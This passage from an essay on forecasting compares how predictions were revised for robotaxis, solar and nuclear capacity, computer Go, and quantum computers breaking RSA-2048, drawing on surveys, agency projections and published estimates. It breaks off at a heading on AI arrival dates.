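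Expectations for privately owned cars fell more. In 2023, 52% of respondents thought the mass market would move to cars that let the driver look away at least some of the time. In 2025, 39% did, while 49% expected advanced driver assistance to dominate in 2035. About 60% named regulation as the main bottleneck in the first two rounds, but high costs ranked first in the third. Respondents in 2023 estimated that getting a driverless taxi to its first commercial launch would cost more than $5 billion, twice the earlier estimate.

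### Brooks's dates and how he scores them

Brooks made his predictions about self-driving cars on 1 January 2018, near the height of optimism about them. In each prediction about taxis, he gave a year before which he thought the service would not exist in the United States.

| Service | No earlier than | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Brooks doesn't count Cruise's 2023 service in San Francisco, because people intervened remotely |
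| Ten major cities, with cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Brooks declared it correct in mid-2026 |
| One major city, with any pick-up point | 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | 2035 | Open |

In his January 2025 update, Brooks conceded that the San Francisco service "looks and feels" like the one he had forecast, and that it came eight years early. But he doesn't think it fully counts, because people at Waymo can tell a stuck car what to do. He believes they do this every few miles, though the companies don't publish the figure. He scores such cases as "hemming and hawing", meaning that companies have delivered something like what they promised, but not quite the same.

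This objection has some merit, because companies promised cars without human help, and remote staff cost money. But in his mid-2026 review, Brooks relaxed the rule for his 50-city prediction to count services with remote helpers, and found that the prediction would still hold. Under the relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction has failed. If he keeps the strict definition, he has shown that nobody has built a car that needs no help, but he missed the arrival of a service that people would use in place of a taxi.

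His forecasts were much more accurate than the executives'. He keeps a list of 20 predictions that company leaders had made by 2017. By January 2026, 18 had passed their dates, and none of those had come true, even late. But he was also too optimistic himself, and about more than taxis. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now says that forecast is "in grave danger".

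### Waymo in late 2026

In October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs. By August 2025, it had about 1,800 cars in five cities, according to an estimate Brooks reproduces. In November 2026, it was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is not far above the US total in McKinsey's third survey, so the fastest growth may have come earlier, although both figures are minimums.

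The safety record on those streets is good. Waymo calculates that over the same 271 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a smaller but still large advantage from an independent study, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned Sataua that Waymo's cars and software keep changing, so a record built up over several years may not describe the current version.

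Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, paused them across the country in May 2026 after safety incidents, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's regulator called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard" and barred it on 11 November. Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. The company says nobody was hurt and no cars collided.

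These incidents also show a limit of the calculation above, which treats failures as independent. Three cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same roadworks. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but so many sent confirmation requests to staff at once that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions. The average number of crashes per mile is a poor measure of that kind of failure, so a regulator may reasonably restrict a service even if its average is excellent.

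### Errors in both directions

Forecasts that gave near dates look worst for privately owned cars. Nissan promised a car for 2020 that would handle city traffic by itself, and nobody was selling one in late 2026. If the standard is a taxi service in part of one city, Google's forecast of 2017 to 2020 was right if the Phoenix suburbs count, but about four years too early if the service had to cover a major city like San Francisco. Cruise might once have met a similar standard, but General Motors suspended it in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and closed it a year later. Companies that leave the field stop revising their dates, so a later average of forecasts can leave out their failures.

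Sceptics made the opposite error soon afterwards. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* called them "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Cruise's failure was weak evidence about Waymo, which was running a citywide service in San Francisco by the end of the year. Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeeded in the US. Tesla has since begun unsupervised service, though its 3.3 million miles by October were only about 1% of Waymo's total through June.

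Some forecasts with later dates were accurate. In 2019, Urmson forecast self-driving cars in a handful of cities between 2024 and 2029, and Waymo operated in five in 2025. Thrun's 2007 forecast that cars would drive people around by 2030 has also held up, and he made it before any company had announced a product.

However, past revisions are a poor guide to the next one. Urmson's forecast dates had slipped by 1.8 years per year, and McKinsey's by at least one year per year between 2021 and 2023. Anyone who extended either trend would have concluded that driverless taxis were never coming, but San Francisco got them about five years later in Urmson's case and about a year later in McKinsey's.

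## Solar power and nuclear power: projections raised or cut year after year

Changes in official projections for solar and nuclear power were much easier to predict than changes in forecasts for driverless taxis. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, kept raising its solar projections for well over a decade. In the 1970s and 1980s, nuclear agencies kept cutting their projections of world reactor capacity in 2000.

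Solar panels and reactors already worked when these series began, so the projections are of how much of each the world would build, in gigawatts (GW). A large reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. We can turn such a projection into a date by finding when it passes a fixed number of gigawatts.

### Solar capacity in successive editions

The 2010 edition of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected about 85 GW of solar capacity for 2017, according to DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018). The world passed 85 GW in 2012 and had 402 GW by the end of 2017. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) compares later editions. The IEA's main scenario in 2015 had 1,405 GW in 2050, a level the world had already passed by 2023, when it had 1,610 GW. The 2024 edition put the 2050 figure at over 16,000 GW.

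The table shows when solar capacity passes two fixed levels in the main scenario of three editions.

| Edition | Passes 1,400 GW | Passes 3,000 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2050 | After 2050 |
| 2018 | About 2028 | About 2045 |
| 2022 | About 2024 | 2030 |
| What happened | 2023 | 2026 |

The 2018 dates follow from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), which reported that the IEA projected yearly additions would fall from 97 GW in 2017 to 90 GW by 2035. The 2045 date assumes that they stay at 90 GW afterwards. The 2026 date comes from de l'Epine (2026), of an international solar research programme, who reported that the world had 2,900 GW at the end of 2025 and had passed 3,000 GW by April 2026. Statisticians disagree about whether to count the direct current that panels produce or the smaller alternating current that reaches the grid. If they count alternating current,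 the world might reach 3,000 GW about a year later, still well before 2030.

In 2015, solar capacity was projected to reach 1,400 GW in 35 years, but it took eight. Between the 2015 and 2018 editions, the projected date moved 22 years earlier. That is a slip rate of about −7, meaning the date moved about seven years earlier for each year that passed, nearly as fast as in the Metaculus AGI forecast.

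The IEA raised its projections for batteries even faster. Evans and Viisainen note that in 2022 it projected 1,296 GW of battery storage in 2050. Two years later it projected 1,630 GW in 2030, so the date for reaching 1,296 GW had moved more than 20 years earlier. In one year, the IEA also raised its estimate of the oil that electric vehicles would displace in 2030 from four million barrels a day to six million.

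The latest solar revisions are much smaller. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, reported that the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition, despite the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The 2024 edition projected that solar would overtake coal as a source of electricity by 2033. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) gives 2035 for the new edition. If both dates refer to the same scenario, the slip rate has risen from steeply negative to about 1.

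### Straight lines through exponential growth

The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made these revisions famous with a chart that plots each edition's projection alongside the amount of solar the world installed. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the chart's pattern, in which the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest figures, then projected that yearly installations would stay near that level.

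If installations are really growing at a steady rate g, this method produces predictable revisions. Suppose the world installs an amount a this year, and the IEA projects a for every later year. Next year's edition will project (1 + g)a, so the revision is ga. The revision after that will be g(1 + g)a:

next revision = (1 + g) × last revision

With growth of 25% a year, each upward revision is a quarter larger than the one before. In Nordhaus's test, the coefficient b would be 1.25 rather than about zero.

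The IEA considered and rejected exponential growth in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published after the 2018 edition. It calculated that continued growth of 27% a year would take yearly installations past 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. It objected that the targets of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year.

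Extending the 27% trend from 2017 gives about 656 GW for 2025. The world installed 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), so the extrapolation was less than 10% too high after eight years. The 2018 edition's main scenario, in which installations declined slowly, implied about 94 GW, less than a sixth of the actual figure. The extrapolation did worse over the short run, giving 200 GW for 2020 when about 140 GW was installed, and it will probably be far too high for 2030.

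Koomey mainly criticizes the IEA for treating government policy as almost the only cause of growth. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% each time cumulative production doubled. In the IEA's 2018 scenario, capacity grew about fivefold by 2035, or about 2.4 doublings, which should have made panels 40–50% cheaper. Yet the scenario had yearly sales shrinking, which is odd for a product whose price is falling that much.

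The IEA answered that cheap panels don't guarantee sales. Solar panels on a grid all produce power at the same hours, so each additional one earns less as solar's share grows. In the IEA's simulations for India, solar became cheaper than coal per unit of electricity by 2025, but after 2030 it became less competitive once the IEA counted the value of having power at the right time. The IEA also pointed to onshore wind, which cost about 30% less than large solar plants in 2017, yet its yearly installations had fallen from 65 GW to 44 GW in two years. This obstacle is real, and de l'Epine now calls curtailment, or switching off plants when there is too much power, a key problem. But in the IEA's scenarios, growth stopped almost immediately, years before solar's share was large enough to cause much trouble.

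Koomey suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on wind and solar. He had earlier helped to find three layers of such limits in a model used by the US government, where they held wind back even under high carbon taxes. Others suspect political pressure. Sven Teske, an energy researcher in Sydney, told DW he had heard unofficially that someone "basically dictated" how much nuclear power the scenarios included. That is hearsay, and forecasters who were not under that pressure also underestimated solar. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF, which sells its forecasts to investors, expected 124 to 157 GW of new solar in 2021, and later raised that to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*.

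### "None of which is a forecast"

The IEA replies that critics misread the *Outlook*. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says the *Outlook* presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". The main scenario describes what follows from policies that governments have adopted or firmly developed. If governments then adopt stronger policies and solar grows faster, the scenario hasn't failed, just as the 1976 fusion plan didn't fail when Congress withheld the money.

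Governments did strengthen their policies. In 2008, China set a 2020 solar target of 1.8 GW, and by the end of 2016 it had raised the target to 105 GW. But cheaper panels were one reason governments could afford higher targets, so the increases were partly foreseeable. Anyone forecasting how much solar the world would build should have expected more than the IEA's scenario showed.

The IEA also publishes figures that it does call forecasts, which can be used to test the reply. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compared three annual forecasts of how much renewable capacity of all kinds the world would add from 2022 to 2026.

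| Year of forecast | Additions in 2022–26 | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +404 GW |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +424 GW |

The IEA attributed the 2022 revision to policies adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine, which it could hardly have foreseen in 2021. But a year later it raised its forecast for 2023 to 2027 by another 728 GW, or 33%, according to Carbon Brief's *World will add enough renewables in five years*.

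The IEA's forecasts were too low even for a single year. During 2020 it expected the pandemic to limit that year's additions to 167 GW, but the total was 280 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. For 2023 it forecast 387 GW a year ahead, and the world added 507 GW, although a change in how the IEA counted solar capacity may explain part of that gap. Governments rarely change policy fast enough to cause errors this large within a year.

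Policy assumptions also can't explain the low solar figures in the IEA's net-zero scenario, which starts from a climate goal and works backwards. In a column for pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer summarize their study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, yearly solar installations peaked at 657 GW in 2040, but the world installed almost that much in 2024. The three researchers also found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so its method worked for a quantity that changes slowly. The IEA's own forecasts also underestimated solar, although "not a forecast" is a fair defence of the stated-policies scenario.

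### Nuclear projections for the year 2000

In 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected about 40 GW of American nuclear capacity by 1980. Utilities then ordered many reactors, and by 1967 the AEC had raised its projection to about 145 GW. The country had about 52 GW in 1980, so the original forecast was much more accurate than the revised one.

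By the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission was projecting 1,000 GW or more of nuclear capacity in the United States by 2000. Its successors cut the projection repeatedly, to less than 200 GW by the early 1980s. Actual capacity in 2000 was just under 100 GW.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, made similar cuts to its global projections. The figures below are approximate.

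| Year of projection | World nuclear capacity in 2000 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4,450 GW | |
| 1976 | 2,300 GW | −48% |
| 1978 | 1,400 GW | −39% |
| 1982 | 830 GW | −41% |
| 1986 | 505 GW | −39% |
| Actual | 350 GW | −31% |

Even the 1986 projection was more than 40% too high, although reactors take so long to build that most of those operating in 2000 were already running or under construction in 1986. World nuclear capacity was still below 505 GW in late 2026.

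Nuclear planners expected too much growth, the opposite of the IEA's mistake with solar. American electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade, and planners expected this to continue while reactors took a growing share. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew much more slowly. Utilities later canceled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978. The lesson from solar, that exponential growth tends to outlast official expectations, would have misled anyone forecasting nuclear power in 1974.

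Solar power also became cheaper while nuclear power became more expensive. Regulators required more safety equipment in reactors, often after construction had begun, and longer construction added interest. Arnulf Grubler found in *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-Up* (2010) that real costs per unit of capacity rose even in France, where a single state utility built series of similar reactors. Factories make solar panels by the million and can keep improving the process, while reactors are large construction projects that engineers adapt to each site.

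The IEA continued to overestimate nuclear power. DW reports that in 2010 the agency projected 470 GW for 2017, when 353 GW was actually in operation. Part of this error is excusable, because Japan shut down its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident and the 353 GW excludes those that were still idle. If they are included, the projection was about 80 GW too high.

### Forecasts from cost trends

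An alternative to judging each technology separately is to extend its cost trend and use past errors to say how far the result can be trusted. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer did this for solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen equipment. They relied mainly on Wright's law, which relates the cost c of a product to its cumulative production x:

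c = c₀ × (x ÷ x₀)^(−b)

Here c₀ and x₀ are the cost and cumulative production at the start. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% per doubling. Way and his colleagues add a random shock to each year's change, and the shocks accumulate, so their forecast is a range of costs that widens with time.

They justified the width of that range with back-tests on more than 50 technologies. In a back-test, the researcher fits the model using only the data available in a past year, forecasts later costs and compares the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for many starting years and technologies shows how large the errors usually are one year ahead, five years ahead and so on. Farmer and François Lafond had shown earlier that errors for very different technologies follow much the same distribution once they are scaled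 by how erratic each technology's costs have been.

Way and his colleagues collected 2,905 projections from standard energy models of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Some modellers had also set minimum costs that they assumed solar could never go below, and real prices had already dropped below several of them.

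Cost trends would have helped in forecasting nuclear power too, at least by the late 1970s, when costs were clearly not falling. But the method has limits. Long cost records exist mostly for technologies that succeeded well enough for someone to keep them. Wright's law also predicts cost from production, so it can't be used alone to predict when solar will reach 3,000 GW. Way and his colleagues used scenarios for production, and found that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels.

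Trend models can also underestimate progress. In 2021, Jing Meng, Way and two colleagues compared trend models' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts by panels of experts. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology.

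### Predicting the next revision

A run of revisions in one direction is easy to find in hindsight, so a fairer test is whether someone who noticed it at the time could have predicted the next revisions. For solar, that test can start in November 2017, when 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy’s rapid growth* (2017) reported Hoekstra's finding that every edition since 2002 had shown solar barely growing or even shrinking. A reader who concluded that the IEA would raise its long-term projections again would have been right for years. As late as 2024, the IEA raised its projection for 2050 by 30% in a single edition.

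Someone who saw the IAEA cut its nuclear projection in 1976 and again in 1978 could have predicted that it would cut the next one, and roughly by how much. Both series therefore had a strong trend in revisions, upward for solar and downward for nuclear. This doesn't strictly prove that the agencies broke the martingale property, because they published single figures rather than probabilities. But five cuts in a row of 30–50%, counting the drop from the last projection to the actual figure, can't plausibly be explained by a small chance of a huge nuclear boom, which would justify only small cuts in most years.

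The direction of the last revision did not predict the reversals. The AEC had raised its projections during the 1960s, so someone who extended that trend in the early 1970s would have expected further increases just before the cuts began. Solar's run of upward revisions was also interrupted in 2025, when the IEA lowered its five-year renewables forecast by 5%. PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030* attributes the cut to policy changes in the United States and China.

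We learn more from how a forecaster produces its numbers than from the direction of its revisions alone. Hoekstra's readers could see that the IEA projected flat installations each year while actual installations grew, so they had reason to expect more upward revisions as long as both continued. The IEA's latest forecast is again flat. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, gives a total of 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2025.

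This time growth may have paused. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData expects installations to drop in 2026, for the first time since 2018, and to recover from 2027. De l'Epine doubts that annual installations can reach 1,000 GW until markets in Africa and Latin America develop, while Lopez and his colleagues expect them to reach that level by 2030. If Lopez and his colleagues are right, the IEA will soon raise its solar forecasts again.

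## Computer Go and quantum code-breaking: forecasts after a striking result

Energy agencies revised their solar and nuclear projections year after year as new figures came in. Forecasters of computer Go and quantum code-breaking have also had to respond to single results that changed the outlook within months. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, which settled when computers would reach that level, but it is still uncertain whether and when quantum computers will break the codes in use today.

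### Go forecasts before 2016

Chess programs win by searching many moves ahead. This worked badly in Go, where a typical position allows about 250 moves and programmers had no reliable way to calculate who was winning. In 1997, shortly after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be another hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

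Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, was far more optimistic in his 2007 article *Cracking Go*. In May 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. He guessed ten years, but said he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by extending programs' recent improvement of about one dan, or amateur rank, per year.

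| Forecast made | Forecaster | Date for beating the best players | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | About 2097, or later | About 81 years too late |
| 2007 | Hsu | By 2017 | None |
| 2014 | Coulom | About 2024 | About 8 years too late |
| 2014 | Bostrom | About 2024, if the trend continued | About 8 years too late |

AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind announced the win in a Nature paper in January 2016, describing it as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, 4–1.

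DeepMind's phrase fits the forecasts of Coulom and Bostrom but not Hsu's. In 2007 Hsu predicted success within ten years, and he was right about the date, although he expected success to come from brute-force search, the method Deep Blue used. In 2014 Coulom said success was about ten years away, and the machine arrived less than two years later. Together, Hsu's and Coulom's forecasts look like the fusion joke, with its slip rate of 1. Two forecasts by different people are not a series, but they show that a technology can seem stuck at ten years away just before it arrives.

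People who followed the field closely had reason to revise their forecasts before AlphaGo played anyone. In December 2014, Chris Maddison and three colleagues published *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their network chose moves without searching ahead, and it won 97% of its games against GNU Go, an established program.

### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (February 2016), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo's jump looked less sudden given the earlier trend and the amount of hardware DeepMind had used. The Nature paper's ratings allow a rough check. On their scale, a gap of 230 points corresponds to about one dan and gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning.

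| Program in 2015 | Graphics processors | Rating | Dan ranks above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 0 | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2,181 | 1.1 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2,890 | 4.2 |
| AlphaGo | 176 | 3,140 | 5.3 |

At a rate of one dan per year, the largest version of AlphaGo was about five years ahead of Crazy Stone, while the version with one graphics processor was only about one year ahead. This comparison exaggerates the role of hardware, so it supports Brundage less than it seems to. AlphaGo's networks needed graphics processors to run at a useful speed, and Crazy Stone had no networks that could have used them. The gain came from the new method and the extra computing power working together, so it can't be cleanly divided between them.

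Later versions of AlphaGo are better evidence that the trend broke. DeepMind gave the version that beat Lee a rating of 3,739, almost 600 points above the version that had beaten Fan five months earlier. In October 2017 it rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. Ratings based mainly on games between related programs may exaggerate the gaps, but AlphaGo Zero also beat the Lee version 100–0. Extra hardware during play explains part of the first jump but can't explain the second, because AlphaGo Zero ran on only four of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the version that played Lee.

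Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts were therefore reasonable given the existing trend, but that trend came from small teams with modest hardware. A rich laboratory then entered the field with a new method. Its money was one reason the Go forecasts failed, as a lack of expected funding was for the fusion forecasts.

### A survey about breaking RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a widely used form of encryption that an attacker could break by factoring a 2048-bit number. Ordinary computers can't do this in any practical time, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that a large enough quantum computer could use to do it. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are very prone to error, so engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit.

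Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, has published a yearly survey of quantum experts. Respondents answer the same question each year, estimating the chance that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum machine that can factor a 2048-bit number in under a day (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*). They choose from seven ranges, and the middle one, labelled "~50%", runs from 30% to 70%.

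The table combines that edition with the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2022* (2022) and *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*. It also draws on *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), PostQuantum's article about the latest edition. The last column gives the average of the low ends of the experts' chosen ranges, followed by the average of the high ends.

| Edition | Experts | About 50% or more within 10 years | About 50% or more within 15 years | Average chance within 10 years |
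|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 22 | 23% | 50% | |
| 2022 | 40 | 23% | 55% | 10–27% |
| 2023 | 37 | 27% | 54% | 17% at the low end |
| 2024 | 32 | 31% | 66% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 50% | 69% | 28–49% |

The shares for 2019 come from *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), which reports that these experts considered success "likely or highly likely". On the survey's scale, "likely" means above 70%, so the shares of experts who gave at least even odds in 2019 may have been higher. In between, the panel grew to 47, and the 2021 edition's middle estimate was about 15 years, according to Inside Quantum Technology.

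Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, say the experts believe the timeline has accelerated. However, "within 10 years" meant by 2032 in the 2022 edition and by 2035 in the 2025 edition, so an expert who never changed their forecast for any date would still give a higher ten-year chance in each new edition.

The 2022 answers for 10 and 15 years imply an average chance of roughly 23–44% by 2035, while the 2025 edition gives 28–49%. So about 12 of the 18 points by which the low figure rose come from the passage of time, and only about five from a revision. The 2024 answers also imply a low figure of 23% for 2035, so the revision came between the 2024 and 2025 editions. It is equivalent to moving the whole forecast about one year earlier.

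Even that shift could be noise. In a panel of 26, one expert who moves from the "under 30%" range to the "~50%" range adds 1 point to the low average and 1.5 points to the high one, so three to five such moves would account for the whole revision. According to the 2022 edition, someone whose real estimate is about 30% might switch between those ranges almost at random. The panel also shrank by six members between 2024 and 2025.

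The latest rise looks even smaller against the longer record. In 2019, half the panel thought success likely by about 2035, and in 2025, half thought the odds of success by then were about even or better. PostQuantum reports that respondents in the first three surveys gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than respondents in later ones, and that Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter venture capital and paused research during the pandemic. One respondent in 2023 had deliberately given about the same probabilities every year since 2019, which is a slip rate of 1.

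### The shrinking machine

The best quantum computers of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). Estimates of the number needed to break RSA-2048 have fallen much faster than qubit counts have risen. To make these estimates, researchers choose a method, assume an error rate and speed for a machine that nobody has built, and calculate how many qubits it would need.

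In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues put the requirement at about a billion physical qubits. Craig Gidney, of Google, and Martin Ekerå reduced it to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney alone to under a million in May 2025. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) brought it below 100,000 with error-correcting codes that need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit but more connections between the physical qubits. A follow-up, *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026), limited each qubit to eight fixed connections, which raised the total somewhat. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo (2026) used superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

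| Date | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and colleagues | About 1 billion | About a day |
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| September 2026 | Pinnacle with fixed connections | 120,820 | Up to a month |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo, small version | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
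| October 2026 | Pappalardo, fast version | About 611,000 | 1.25 hours |

According to the title of another March 2026 paper, which *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites, Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits. Researchers have also cut the number of steps. Gidney and Ekerå's design needed 2.7 billion Toffolis, the most resource-intensive basic operations, and *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to find circuits that need fewer than a billion.

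The smallest estimates depend on the most favourable assumptions. Pappalardo's calculation assumes that one type of error never occurs. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's assumes a chip with a million qubits has no defective ones. Several of the machines are also smaller because they take longer to break the code. The survey asks about breaking it within 24 hours, and Gidney's 2025 machine would take longer than that.

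These estimates also show that forecasts based on hardware alone can miss reductions in the number of qubits needed. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* extrapolated the growth of superconducting machines and gave less than 5% confidence that one would break RSA-2048 before 2039. But the model held the requirement fixed at about 4,100 logical qubits, and by 2025 three French researchers had reduced it to 1,730.

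### Whether one year was too small a move

If the largest machines double in size every two years, a 20-fold cut in the required size saves 4.3 doublings, which would bring the arrival date almost nine years closer. By comparison, the survey's shift of about one year looks like severe underreaction.

But forecasters should respond only to the part of a result that they didn't expect. The number of qubits required fell 50-fold between 2012 and 2019. At the same pace, it would have reached about 700,000 by 2025, so Gidney's "under a million" was almost exactly on trend. An expert who in 2019 expected such progress to continue had little reason to change their forecast when the paper appeared.

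PostQuantum reports that the experts cited Gidney's paper in the 2025 edition, but also praised Willow, a Google processor on which a logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical one. Willow was a working machine, so it was evidence about hardware as well as theory. The survey can't separate Willow's effect from that of Gidney's paper.

The tenfold drop between May 2025 and February 2026 was much faster than the old trend, even allowing for the different assumptions about connections. The survey had already closed by February, so the next edition will be the first in which experts can take the drop into account.

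### Migration dates

Governments began to bring forward their deadlines for replacing RSA before Gidney's 2025 paper. American policy had aimed to complete most of the work by about 2035, as *Are Enterprises Ready for Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity?* (2025) recounts. Less than six months after a US agency approved the first replacement algorithms in August 2024, the date for retiring RSA on military networks moved five years earlier, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). Australian rules had set a limit of 2030 by 2023, according to a post in the online discussion *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?*

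Canada's deadline for high-priority systems is the end of 2031, and the European Union's for critical infrastructure is the end of 2030. Both published their plans in June 2025, a month after Gidney's paper and probably too soon to be a response to it. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency urged faster migration in December 2026, but the agency's deadline of 1 January 2027 for new equipment was already in its earlier guidance.

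The clearest response came from Google, which in March 2026 set 2029 as its date for migrating to post-quantum cryptography. Its reasons included falling estimates of the quantum resources needed for factoring, as well as progress in hardware and error correction.

These dates are deadlines for replacing vulnerable systems, not forecasts of when the machine will arrive. Attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later, so Mosca's rule is to add the time the data must stay secret to the time migration takes. If those are ten and seven years, an organisation is already late if the machine is less than 17 years away. Gidney endorsed phasing out vulnerable systems from 2030 even though he did not expect a large enough machine by then. A deadline can therefore change because a small risk has grown or because replacement has become easier, even if the median forecast for the machine's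 arrival stays the same.

### Justified jumps, reversals and moves that are too small

Lee Sedol's own forecast is the clearest case of someone revising too little. After studying AlphaGo's games against Fan, he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He was probably right that the October version was weaker than he was, but he underestimated how much it would improve in five months. One lost match can't prove that his forecast was irrational, but predicting at most one lost game implied that he thought losing the match was unlikely.

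The Go forecasts can't show whether a large jump in the predicted date would have been justified or later reversed. Coulom, Bostrom and Hsu each gave a single date, and the question was settled two months after DeepMind announced the first match, before anyone could have revised a long-range forecast twice.

Experts in the quantum survey did raise their estimates and later reverse the rise. The 2022 edition describes the previous year's answers as perhaps "extra optimistic", and the chances experts gave for the mid-2030s then fell. But respondents linked the fall to funding and world events, so it isn't good evidence that they had overreacted to a laboratory result.

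Later changes in the average chance of success by 2035 could help show whether the 2025 rise was the right size. Barring major news, a further increase would suggest that the rise was too small, a fall would suggest that it was too large, and no change would suggest that it was justified. But the survey can detect only large changes, because a few experts choosing a different probability range can move the average by five points. Mosca and Piani could test this more precisely by asking each of the 14 people who answered every edition from 2019 to 2024 for an exact probability for the same calendar year.

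## AI arrival dates in researcher surveys and on forecasting platforms

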